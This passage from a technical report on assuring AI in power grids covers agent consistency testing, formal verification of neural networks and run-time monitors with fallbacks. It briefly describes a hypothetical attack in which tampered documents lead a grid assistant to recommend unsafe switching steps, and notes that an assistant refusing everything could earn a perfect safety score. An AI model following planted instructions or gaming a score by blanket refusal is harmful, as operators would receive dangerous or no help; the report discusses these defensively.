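The objection therefore weakens a good result much more than a bad one. If a forecaster fails on a realistic simulated night, the utility learns of a weakness that it can confirm and fix. A simulated rate of one failing day in 1,000 years, however, covers only the causes in the model. If other causes produced one failing day every 15 years, the true rate would be about one in 15 years, and the forecaster would still meet its ten-year target, but with far less margin than the simulation implied.

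A vendor could make this easier to judge by listing the causes it simulated and reporting failure rates for specific conditions, such as failure on 4% of nights at −18°C. The utility could then use its own weather records and climate projections to estimate how often such nights occur. When the forecaster fails in service, engineers should try to reproduce the failure in the simulator. If they can't, the simulator lacks a cause that matters, and the failure rates estimated from it were probably too low.

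## Testing language-model agents for consistency

Language models are much harder to test than learned grid controllers, which choose from a fixed list of actions and can be checked for failure in a simulator. An operator can type any question, paste in a page of alarms or ask for a set of switching steps, and the model can answer in countless ways. As an agent, it can also call tools, such as a power-flow simulator, and use each result to decide what to do next. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats this loop.

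To set and test a failure rate, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, how often each kind of task comes up and what conditions the system operates in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that all three are still poorly defined for language-model agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list every request it will receive. It can also give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can turn off most of the deliberate randomness in many models, but rounding differences and server load can still change an answer.

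### Where utilities use language models

The best-documented use is informal. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, staff were using public AI tools without approval, and one participant estimated that 80 to 90% of people did so. The researchers found no evidence of agents or of safety-critical use, although senior managers may not know everything that happens in a control room. The chat assistants that FERC's auditors found on US grid companies' networks are also in live use.

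Trashchenkov's *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that agents that do grid engineering are still almost entirely experimental. For power plants, *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a laboratory trial in which GPT-4o read live data from a reactor testbed. From 31 measurements, the model correctly concluded that the testbed was producing no power because the control rod was fully inserted, not because equipment had failed, and it recommended a procedure in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. One correct diagnosis shows that the model can do this, but not how often it would succeed.

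### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent completes a task in 90% of independent runs, its chance of completing the task at least once in eight runs (pass@8) is above 99.99%, but its chance of completing it all eight times (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Pass@8 is useful when someone can test every attempt and keep a good one, as programmers often can. Pass^8 matters more for an operator who needs switching steps during a storm, because the operator will probably use the first answer.

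The 43% figure holds only if the agent is equally likely to fail every task. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the other one would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. It would be much easier to manage, because the utility could identify the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

Real agents fall between these two cases. *ORAgentBench* (2026) includes three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 planning and scheduling problems. The agent solved an average of 40% of the 32 easy problems per run. It solved 18 of them at least once but only 7 all three times. If it had had a 40% chance of solving each easy problem on every run, it would have solved only about two all three times, so its failures were partly concentrated on particular problems. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times.

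### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
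| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all of them, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The first version of the paper, released in February 2026, used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, which the researchers corrected in the final version.

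The order of actions matters in switching. To take a line out of service, an operator might open the circuit breaker, open the disconnector, check that the line is dead and then ground it. If one run of an agent swaps the first two steps, it still scores 1 for the kinds of action because it used the same ones, but it scores 0.5 for their order because two of the four positions differ. On a real grid, opening the disconnector first could cause a dangerous electrical arc.

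The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. GPT-4o, an older model, judged whether the agents had broken any rules, which makes the safety scores less certain than the others.

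### What changed as models became more accurate

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The table shows six of the 15 agents from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, in order of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
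| 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is almost five times as high in the last row as in the first, but consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. About four-fifths of the gain in overall reliability comes from predictability. The gain in predictability partly reflects higher accuracy, because the researchers measure predictability with the Brier score. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

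The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, follow the same pattern. They were noticeably more accurate than earlier models but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one set of tasks and 0.61 on the other. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models, scored 0.74 on τ-bench with an accuracy of only 20.5%, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

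The 15 agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for using the same kinds of action, but between 0.58 and 0.78 for taking them in the same order. A different order is often harmless in web research, so these scores don't measure how often an agent would get a switching sequence wrong in a control room.

Most agents handled tool failures well but rephrased requests less well. Rephrasing reduced the most sensitive agent's accuracy by 24%. Two operators who ask for the same thing in different words could therefore get different advice.

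The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. A useful confidence score should usually be higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. For the most accurate agent, this was true only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For the agent that did best on this measure, it was true 75% of the time. An operator who checked only the low-confidence answers would miss many of the errors.

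The scores probably understate progress. The least accurate agents already had robustness scores above 0.9, which left little room for improvement. They also got credit for failing the same tasks every time, so an agent that goes from always failing a task to always completing it gains nothing in outcome consistency. A buyer would learn more from the share of tasks an agent completes in every run, reported alongside the share it completes at least once.

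### Tests on grid tasks

Most tests of language models in power engineering measure whether an agent can do a task, and several run each task only once. Trashchenkov's benchmark has 41 types of task, including calculating fault currents, setting relays and scheduling power plants. A program checks each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the explanation. On new cases in June 2026, two of the three main agents met every physical limit in all 41 tasks, and the third did so in 40. By the formula for failure-free trials, 41 successes out of 41 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

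Weaker models made serious errors. One reported a fault current a thousand times too small, and others scheduled batteries beyond their charge limits. The software around the model also affected scores. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 in one agent program and 0.44 in another, so a utility should test the complete agent it plans to use.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder search. A test grid had 1,035 possible pairs of line or transformer outages, and agents had to find the 20 worst by checking only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across eight versions of the grid. A simple rule that checked the pairs carrying the most power found 52%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. GPT-5.5 had a tool that gave the same ranking, so it would have done better by following it. A conventional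 program can also check all 1,035 pairs, so the language model is hard to justify for this job.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could repair cases in which the standard calculation of a grid's voltages and power flows had no solution. The models had 46 cases on each of two grids and could adjust generator voltages, transformers and equipment that supports voltage. Some runs never found a solution, and others ended in forbidden actions, timeouts or answers in the wrong format. The researchers ran each combination of model, set-up and case once and acknowledge that the results might differ on another attempt. The runs cost about $978 in total, so five runs of everything would have cost roughly $4,900, which is little for a utility deciding whether to rely on such an agent.

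The best evidence of consistency comes from *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026), in which agents simulated short circuits on a model grid with 10,000 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. Four language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, performed each of three tasks ten times. In all 120 sessions, the agent issued the right commands and correctly reported whether the grid had passed each check.

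That is a much better record than any in the Princeton study, but it covers only three fairly simple tasks. Ten successes out of ten on one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The design also helped, because the model only had to turn a request into structured commands and describe the results, while conventional software ran the simulations and checked the limits.

### What a test should count as a failure

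Two of AgentiGrid's 120 reports contained a mistake that the main scores did not capture. GLM-5.3 took the lowest voltage anywhere on the grid and attributed it to the bus where the agent had just added a large customer. It therefore reported a voltage drop of 2.6% of the normal level, when the actual drop was 15.9%. Only one of the three tasks added a customer, and GLM-5.3 made the error in two of its ten runs of that task. An automatic check that looked up each number in the simulation results would have passed both reports, because every number appeared in those results.

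An engineer could approve a connection because of that sentence, so a test should count it as a failure even though the commands were correct. A test should also count it as a failure when a report leaves out a dangerous case. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that a dangerous case is safe, and their measure also counts dangerous cases missing from the report. In their test, however, 52 pairs of outages counted as dangerous and a report could list only 20, so the limit would have made even a perfect report omit 62% of them.

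The definition of success can also be too generous. RestoreBench counts a case as solved if the calculation works and the equipment stays within its power limits, even if voltages are unacceptable. It reports voltages separately, but a buyer who saw only the success rate could assume that the repaired grid was fit to run.

For an assistant that drafts switching steps, a utility could score the answers like this:

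| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right steps in the right order | Success |
| Right steps in a dangerous order | Dangerous failure |
| Right steps with a wrong reading that could mislead the operator | Failure |
| Dangerous step that an operator or other software blocks | Dangerous failure by the assistant |
| "I don't know," or a request for missing information | No answer, with a separate limit on how often |

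The fourth row keeps the assistant's error rate separate from the skill of the person checking its work, who may be less careful at the end of a long night. Without the last row, an assistant could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that is the same each time. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical attack in which someone tampers with the documents a grid assistant reads. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching step that looks consistent with procedure, and an operator short of time accepts it. The assistant might give the same bad advice in all eight of eight runs. Scoring therefore has to compare each answer with an independent calculation or an expert's solution, though these checks can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, all three agents located a fault correctly, but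 a bug in the scoring program marked them wrong.

### Whether better models will close the gap

An agent that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent, so there is a reasonable case that more capable models will become consistent without any other fix. Small gains in accuracy also compound over repeated runs, so raising the success rate of a single run from 90% to 99% raises the chance of eight successes in a row from 43% to 92%. AgentiGrid's results with newer models also support this case.

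Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that people keep giving them harder ones. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. The researchers also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, where the agent works with a limited set of tools, than on GAIA's open-ended tasks. Together with AgentiGrid, this suggests that a utility can make a model more consistent by limiting what it is allowed to do, without waiting for a better model.

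Better models may well close most of the gap on routine tasks, but a utility would still have to measure consistency to confirm it. Suppose the operators of the invented grid ask an assistant for 1,000 switching plans a year and will accept one dangerous plan in ten years. The target is then a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and showing that the assistant meets it takes about 30,000 runs without a dangerous plan. At roughly 50 cents a run, the average in RestoreBench, those runs would cost $15,000.

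Paying for the 30,000 runs would be easier than designing them. Runs that repeated the same 30 plans would be good evidence about those plans but very little evidence about others, so the utility would need thousands of different situations, each with an answer it could check. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) lists updates to a vendor's hosted model among the things that can change an agent's actions, so the results might apply only until the next update. An assistant that fails one time in ten may still save time for an engineer who recalculates everything it produces, but letting it send commands to a breaker would require the full test.

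## Proving limits on a neural network's output

Engineers can test a neural network on only a tiny share of the inputs it could receive. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% by the 3/p rule, and the tests would not show how bad a failure could be. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a chosen set, tested or not.

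An engineer describes a set of inputs, for example every temperature from −8°C to 38°C combined with every level of recent demand from 25,000 to 50,000 MW. The engineer then states a limit, such as "the forecast never falls below 20,000 MW." A program called a verifier tries to prove that the limit holds for every input in the set. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the limit) or run out of time. *E-Globe* (2026) describes the task as finding the network's worst output over the whole set, since every output is acceptable if the worst one is.

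### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually applies a function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

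y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Interval bounds are the quickest way to find limits on y. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output is between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output is also between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 + 1 = 2.

That bound is correct but too high. The first neuron outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. They can never both output 1, but the interval method doesn't account for this because it treats each neuron's range separately.

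Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact maximum, which is 1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Suppose the safety limit is 1.5. The network never exceeds it, but interval bounds cannot prove this because they only show that y is at most 2. Splitting does prove it. If the limit were 0.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by calculating y.

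Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each neuron whose total could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 150 such neurons could produce up to 2¹⁵⁰ cases, or about 10⁴⁵. Many combinations are impossible, such as both neurons in the example being positive, but the verifier needs some computation to rule them out.

### From quick bounds to exact answers

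Linear bounds are a better quick method. The verifier encloses each neuron's output between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the bound is exact without any splitting. Linear bounds do better here because they preserve how each neuron depends on the inputs, but they still leave gaps. When x₁ equals x₂, the network's output is 0, but the bound is still 1. In a network with many layers, these gaps can add up until the final bound is too loose to prove anything.

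Branch and bound starts with quick bounds for the whole set of inputs. If these do not settle whether the limit holds, the verifier divides the set and calculates new bounds for each part. In the example, halving the range of each input creates four squares, and even interval bounds then show that y is at most 1 in every square. The verifier keeps splitting only the parts it has not yet proved. It can also split on whether a neuron's total is positive or negative.

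The same method can also find the worst output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the verifier can discard any part whose bound is no worse than the worst output already found. The true worst case lies between that output and the worst remaining bound, and more splitting narrows the gap.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a graphics processor can calculate bounds for many parts at once. But the number of parts can grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on rules of thumb to limit it.

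Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly as an optimization problem. Each neuron gets a switch, r, that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with total z between −1 and 1 and output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ r, a ≤ z + 1 − r

The constraints force a to be 0 when r is 0 and to equal z when r is 1. A standard solver can then search for the largest output, which is exactly 1 in the example. The difficulty is again the number of switches, one for each neuron that could be either on or off.

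### What current tools can handle

An annual contest, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems using computers of equal cost. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

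| Network's task | Parameters | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Approximating optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Classifying images into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

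The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The photograph classifier is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification problems involved changes to only a single pixel. The small transformer contains functions that are harder to enclose with straight lines. A vendor's claim to have verified a network with a million parameters therefore means little unless the vendor also states the set of inputs covered and the limit proved on the output.

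The power-flow problems are the closest to infrastructure. In each one, a verifier must determine whether small changes in customers' demand could make a neural network's proposed settings break a physical limit by more than a stated tolerance. With about ten minutes allowed for each problem, the winner proved 62 of the 69 and found counterexamples to six. The choice of tool matters, since the verifier in third place overall settled only 40.

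Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That result is hard to trust, because the tool made ten errors on other problems and the transformer set contains almost no counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

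A utility can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the contest is to have verifiers produce proofs that other software can check. Until they do, a utility could require two independently written tools to agree. Writing a second tool has become easier. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build the contest's runner-up in two months, and that verifier made no errors in the main track.

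Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every number, so its output could cross a proven limit. The contest's organizers had to write special rules for counterexamples close enough to the limit for rounding to matter. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need.

### Proofs about grid-security classifiers

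Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) were the first to apply these methods to power systems, in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They studied networks that classify a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe, for example by whether it could withstand the loss of a line. Such a network can screen states about 1,000 times as fast as conventional calculations. But its test accuracy alone can be misleading. On a 14-bus grid, their network was right 99.8% of the time, but always answering "unsafe" would have been right 99.0% of the time.

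Researchers used mixed-integer programming to find how far generation on a 162-bus grid could rise from its minimum before a neural network might classify the grid's state as safe. They proved that the neural network always classifies the state as unsafe while every power plant and wind farm is below 65.2% of its range. The true threshold is 66.2%, so the neural network can classify a state as safe when generation is still slightly too low. The proof revealed this dangerous error even though the neural network had 99.7% test accuracy.

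The first attempt at this proof had not finished after 50 minutes. Retraining the network with 80% of its weights set to zero let the solver finish in 22 seconds. The proof also needed a rule that generation must equal demand, which excluded impossible inputs. Without that rule, the solver could prove the "unsafe" answer only up to 59.4%.

### Worst cases in power-flow networks

Optimal power flow calculations find the cheapest output for each power plant while keeping voltages, line flows and plant outputs within limits. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster than a conventional solver. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) reports proven worst-case violations of these limits up to ten times as large as those found by conventional methods, on grids of up to 300 buses. The worst cases lay at the edges of the training input range, and training on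 a wider range than the network would meet in use reduced these violations. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021), building the grid's equations into training also reduced worst-case violations for a simplified version of the problem.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, addressed the full AC problem on test grids with 57 to 793 buses. Their main design predicts the voltage at every bus, and standard equations then give the line flows and plant outputs. This design was up to 60,000 times as fast as the conventional solver.

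Each network was trained in two ways. Ordinary training penalizes violations only on the examples in the training data. Worst-case training also penalizes a quickly computed linear bound on the worst violation over the whole range of demand. On the largest grid, this lengthened training from 20 hours to 28.

Afterward, they used alpha-beta-CROWN to find the lowest upper limit on violations that they could prove. This verifier can only test a stated limit, so they narrowed the range step by step. If it proved that violations stay below 1, they tried 0.5. If it then found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried 0.75.

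The table shows how far voltages could go beyond their permitted range, in units of the normal voltage. The average violation in the tests rounded to zero for every network.

| Test grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Worst-case training: worst of 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
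| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

With ordinary training, the true worst violation on the 793-bus grid could be between 0.01 and 53 times the normal voltage. Much of that gap may come from loose bounds, since Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after a few minutes. Worst-case training narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.35. It is unclear how much the network itself improved, because the worst violation found in tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Part of the benefit may be that the network became easier to analyze. That is still useful to a utility, which can rely only on proven limits, but a violation of 0.35 is too large for a real grid.

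The best result was for line flows on the 57-bus grid, where worst-case training reduced the proven upper bound on overloads to zero. On the 793-bus grid, the bound fell from 38.33 to 2.12 in the study's units.

Proofs about voltages and line flows are more valuable than proofs about plant outputs. If a neural network sets a 400 MW plant's output to 450 MW, a line of ordinary code can reduce the setting to 400 MW. Code cannot cap a voltage or line flow this way, because these result from the physics of the whole grid.

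Worst-case training also made the predicted voltages less consistent with real demand. The voltages imply a certain demand at each bus, and on the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch between implied and real demand at individual buses rose from about 10% to 15%, although the errors nearly canceled out across the grid. A proof that the predicted voltages are almost within limits is less reassuring if they correspond to somewhat different demand from the real grid's.

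A second design avoids the mismatch by predicting only the power plants' settings and using a conventional solver to calculate the rest. But the verifier can't analyze the solver's repeated calculations, so this design has no proven upper limit on line overloads. In tests on the 300-bus grid, some overloads were larger with worst-case training than without it.

### Faulty or manipulated measurements

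The same methods can show how much wrong measurements could affect a network's output. The engineer starts from one set of readings, allows each to change by up to a chosen amount, and asks the verifier for the worst result. A proof covers every combination of changes within those limits, whether a worn sensor or an intruder caused them.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested their classifiers this way. On the 14-bus grid, changing the inputs by 0.5% could turn a correct "safe" into a false "unsafe." In more than 99% of test cases on the 162-bus grid, no input change of up to 1% could alter the answer. Some changes in the answer were correct, because a small change in the inputs can make a grid unsafe, so the researchers checked each one with a conventional calculation before counting it as an error.

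Counterexamples are also useful training data. For a 9-bus grid, researchers found 1,152 counterexamples among the training cases, added them to the training data, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test cases in which an input change of up to 1% could cause a false answer fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The limit on the demand forecaster's output has to allow for the real effects of temperature. Demand on the invented grid rises by about 1,600 MW for each degree Celsius on a hot weekday, and training the forecaster not to respond to temperature would make its forecasts worse.

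A useful set of inputs might allow any one of 20 weather stations to be wrong by up to 10°C. If the model gives the stations equal weight, one bad station can shift the average temperature by half a degree and the forecast by about 800 MW. A verifier could check that no error in this set shifts the real network's forecast by more than that. The proof would not cover an intruder who altered all 20 stations, so the utility would also need run-time checks that reject implausible readings.

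### What a proof leaves out

A proof does not apply outside the set of inputs it covers. Giraud and colleagues let each customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, so their ceilings would not apply in a cold spell that pushed demand to 105%.

Engineers can choose a wider set of inputs, even one beyond the training data, because a verifier needs only the network's weights. For the forecaster, they could check every temperature down to −20°C and try to prove that the forecast never falls as the weather gets colder. The 2026 contest included similar checks on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. However, the forecaster could pass its check and still fail on the −18°C night, because its forecast could be higher than on any milder night but still far too low.

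A wider set also contains more situations that will never occur, such as 38°C at midnight in January. A counterexample shows only that a failure is mathematically possible, and simulation is better suited to estimating how likely it is.

Proofs about a grid also depend on the equations that describe it. If a line is out for repair, or the utility's database lists the wrong electrical properties for it, the proof applies to a different grid. These details can matter a great deal. Giraud and colleagues calculate that on a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 units produces a current error of about 50 units.

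Many proofs cover only one decision at a time. An AI controller might keep every command within a battery's power limit and still empty the battery before the evening peak. To rule that out, engineers have to verify the controller and the battery together over many steps, and the bounds can get looser at each step. *Closing the Loop* applies branch and bound to such feedback systems. Proofs for power-flow networks do not yet cover limits on how quickly a plant can change its output.

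Requirements are hardest to prove when nobody can write them as a formula. Whether the forecaster stays within its 3,000 MW margin depends on tomorrow's demand, which no formula can give. Engineers could use the heat-based estimate of demand from the simulation, then prove that the forecast is never more than 2,000 MW below it. That would guarantee the 3,000 MW margin only if the estimate were never more than 1,000 MW below actual demand, which they would have to establish from data.

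Language poses a similar difficulty. One set of contest problems used small networks that classify sentences, for example by recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers a range for each number. Nobody can say exactly which sentences fall within those ranges, so even a correct proof does not guarantee that the network will recognize every way of asking the question.

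## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

Engineers can prove limits on a neural network's output only for the inputs they choose, and their tests are evidence only about conditions like the ones they tested. An AI system in service will eventually encounter other conditions. Run-time assurance prepares for them by having a simpler system, which engineers can check thoroughly, monitor the AI while it works and hand control to a fallback before the AI can do harm.

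### How run-time assurance works

Aviation has a published standard for this. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, is mainly for drones with functions that engineers cannot certify in the usual way, such as machine learning. The process has five steps:

1. An input manager discards impossible readings and checks the remaining data for consistency.
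2. The AI proposes an action.
3. A safety monitor compares the proposal, or the state of the whole aircraft, with a threshold.
4. If either crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the AI and connects the fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function.
5. The monitor may give control back to the AI once its behavior is acceptable again.

A utility could use the same design for a grid battery. An AI controller would decide when to charge and discharge based on prices, and a short program would monitor the charge level. The fallback would charge the battery at full power until the level was safe.

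The idea of falling back safely is older than modern machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper that named it the Simplex architecture and to a later paper by Sha, who described it as "using simplicity to control complexity." According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and they have to design the rule for switching between controllers separately for each use.

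*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of a monitor and fallback for AI as limiting what a learned controller is allowed to do, without having to verify the controller itself. This makes testing much shorter. Suppose an AI controller misbehaves on one day in 100, the monitor misses one in 100 of those days, and the fallback fails one in 100 times it takes over. Harm then occurs about once in 5,000 days, or 14 years. Showing each of the three rates with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, and engineers can create the trials for the monitor and the fallback in a simulator. Showing the 14-year rate directly would take more than 40 years.

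The calculation assumes that the monitor and the fallback do not fail for the same reasons as the AI, and that both work wherever the AI does. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every operating condition needs a monitor to detect misbehavior and a fallback to keep the system safe. If a monitor works down to −25°C but engineers have shown that the fallback is safe only down to −18°C, the AI is not allowed to run below −18°C. The monitor, switch and fallback must also meet the level of assurance that the AI's job would normally require, although the fallback may perform less well than the AI.

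### When switching comes too late

A monitor that waits for the system to break a limit will often act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The paper therefore separates the states that break no limit from the smaller set in which the controller can still avoid breaking one.

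The grid battery has a similar problem. Suppose it must hold 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) by 5 p.m. and can charge at no more than 50 MW. If it holds 90 MWh at 3 p.m., it has not yet broken any rule, but two hours of charging at full power will bring it only to 190 MWh. The fallback has to take over while the battery can still reach 200 MWh, which at 3 p.m. requires a charge of at least 100 MWh.

Even that is too late if the monitor checks only every 15 minutes. Between checks, the AI could discharge 12.5 MWh when the fallback would have added 12.5 MWh, so the threshold at 3 p.m. has to be 125 MWh.

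ASTM's approach uses two boundaries. The system must never cross the outer one, and the fallback takes over at the inner one. If the system still crosses the outer boundary after the fallback takes over, the arrangement has failed. Designers must measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and allow for it when they set the inner boundary.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to control the voltage from solar panels in a microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. A conventional controller was the fallback. They proved which states the conventional controller could recover from, then derived a rule that switches to it whenever the network's next command might lead outside those states.

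A test of the rule used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 simulated runs, the switch came about three time steps (roughly 9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed its limit. In another 100 runs, the trained neural network never triggered the switch and brought the voltage to its target in about 30% less time than the conventional controller. All the runs were in an industrial simulator, and the proof depends on a mathematical model of the microgrid, whose voltages differed from the simulator's by no more than about 0.2%.

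Switching to the fallback earlier is safer, but it narrows the range of states in which the AI can operate. How much it narrows depends on how precisely engineers know which states the fallback can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main limit on Simplex, because a cautious estimate of the recoverable region forces early switching. For mobile robots, it proposes using several fallback controllers and calculating the safe region for current conditions while the robot is moving.

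Chattering, or frequent switching between the AI and the fallback, can also disturb the equipment. Damare and colleagues reduce it by returning control to the neural network only when the voltage seems likely to stay safe for several more steps.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The battery's monitor can read the charge level directly. A demand forecaster is harder to monitor because nobody knows its error until the next day. Before then, a monitor can check only whether the model's inputs resemble its training and test data.

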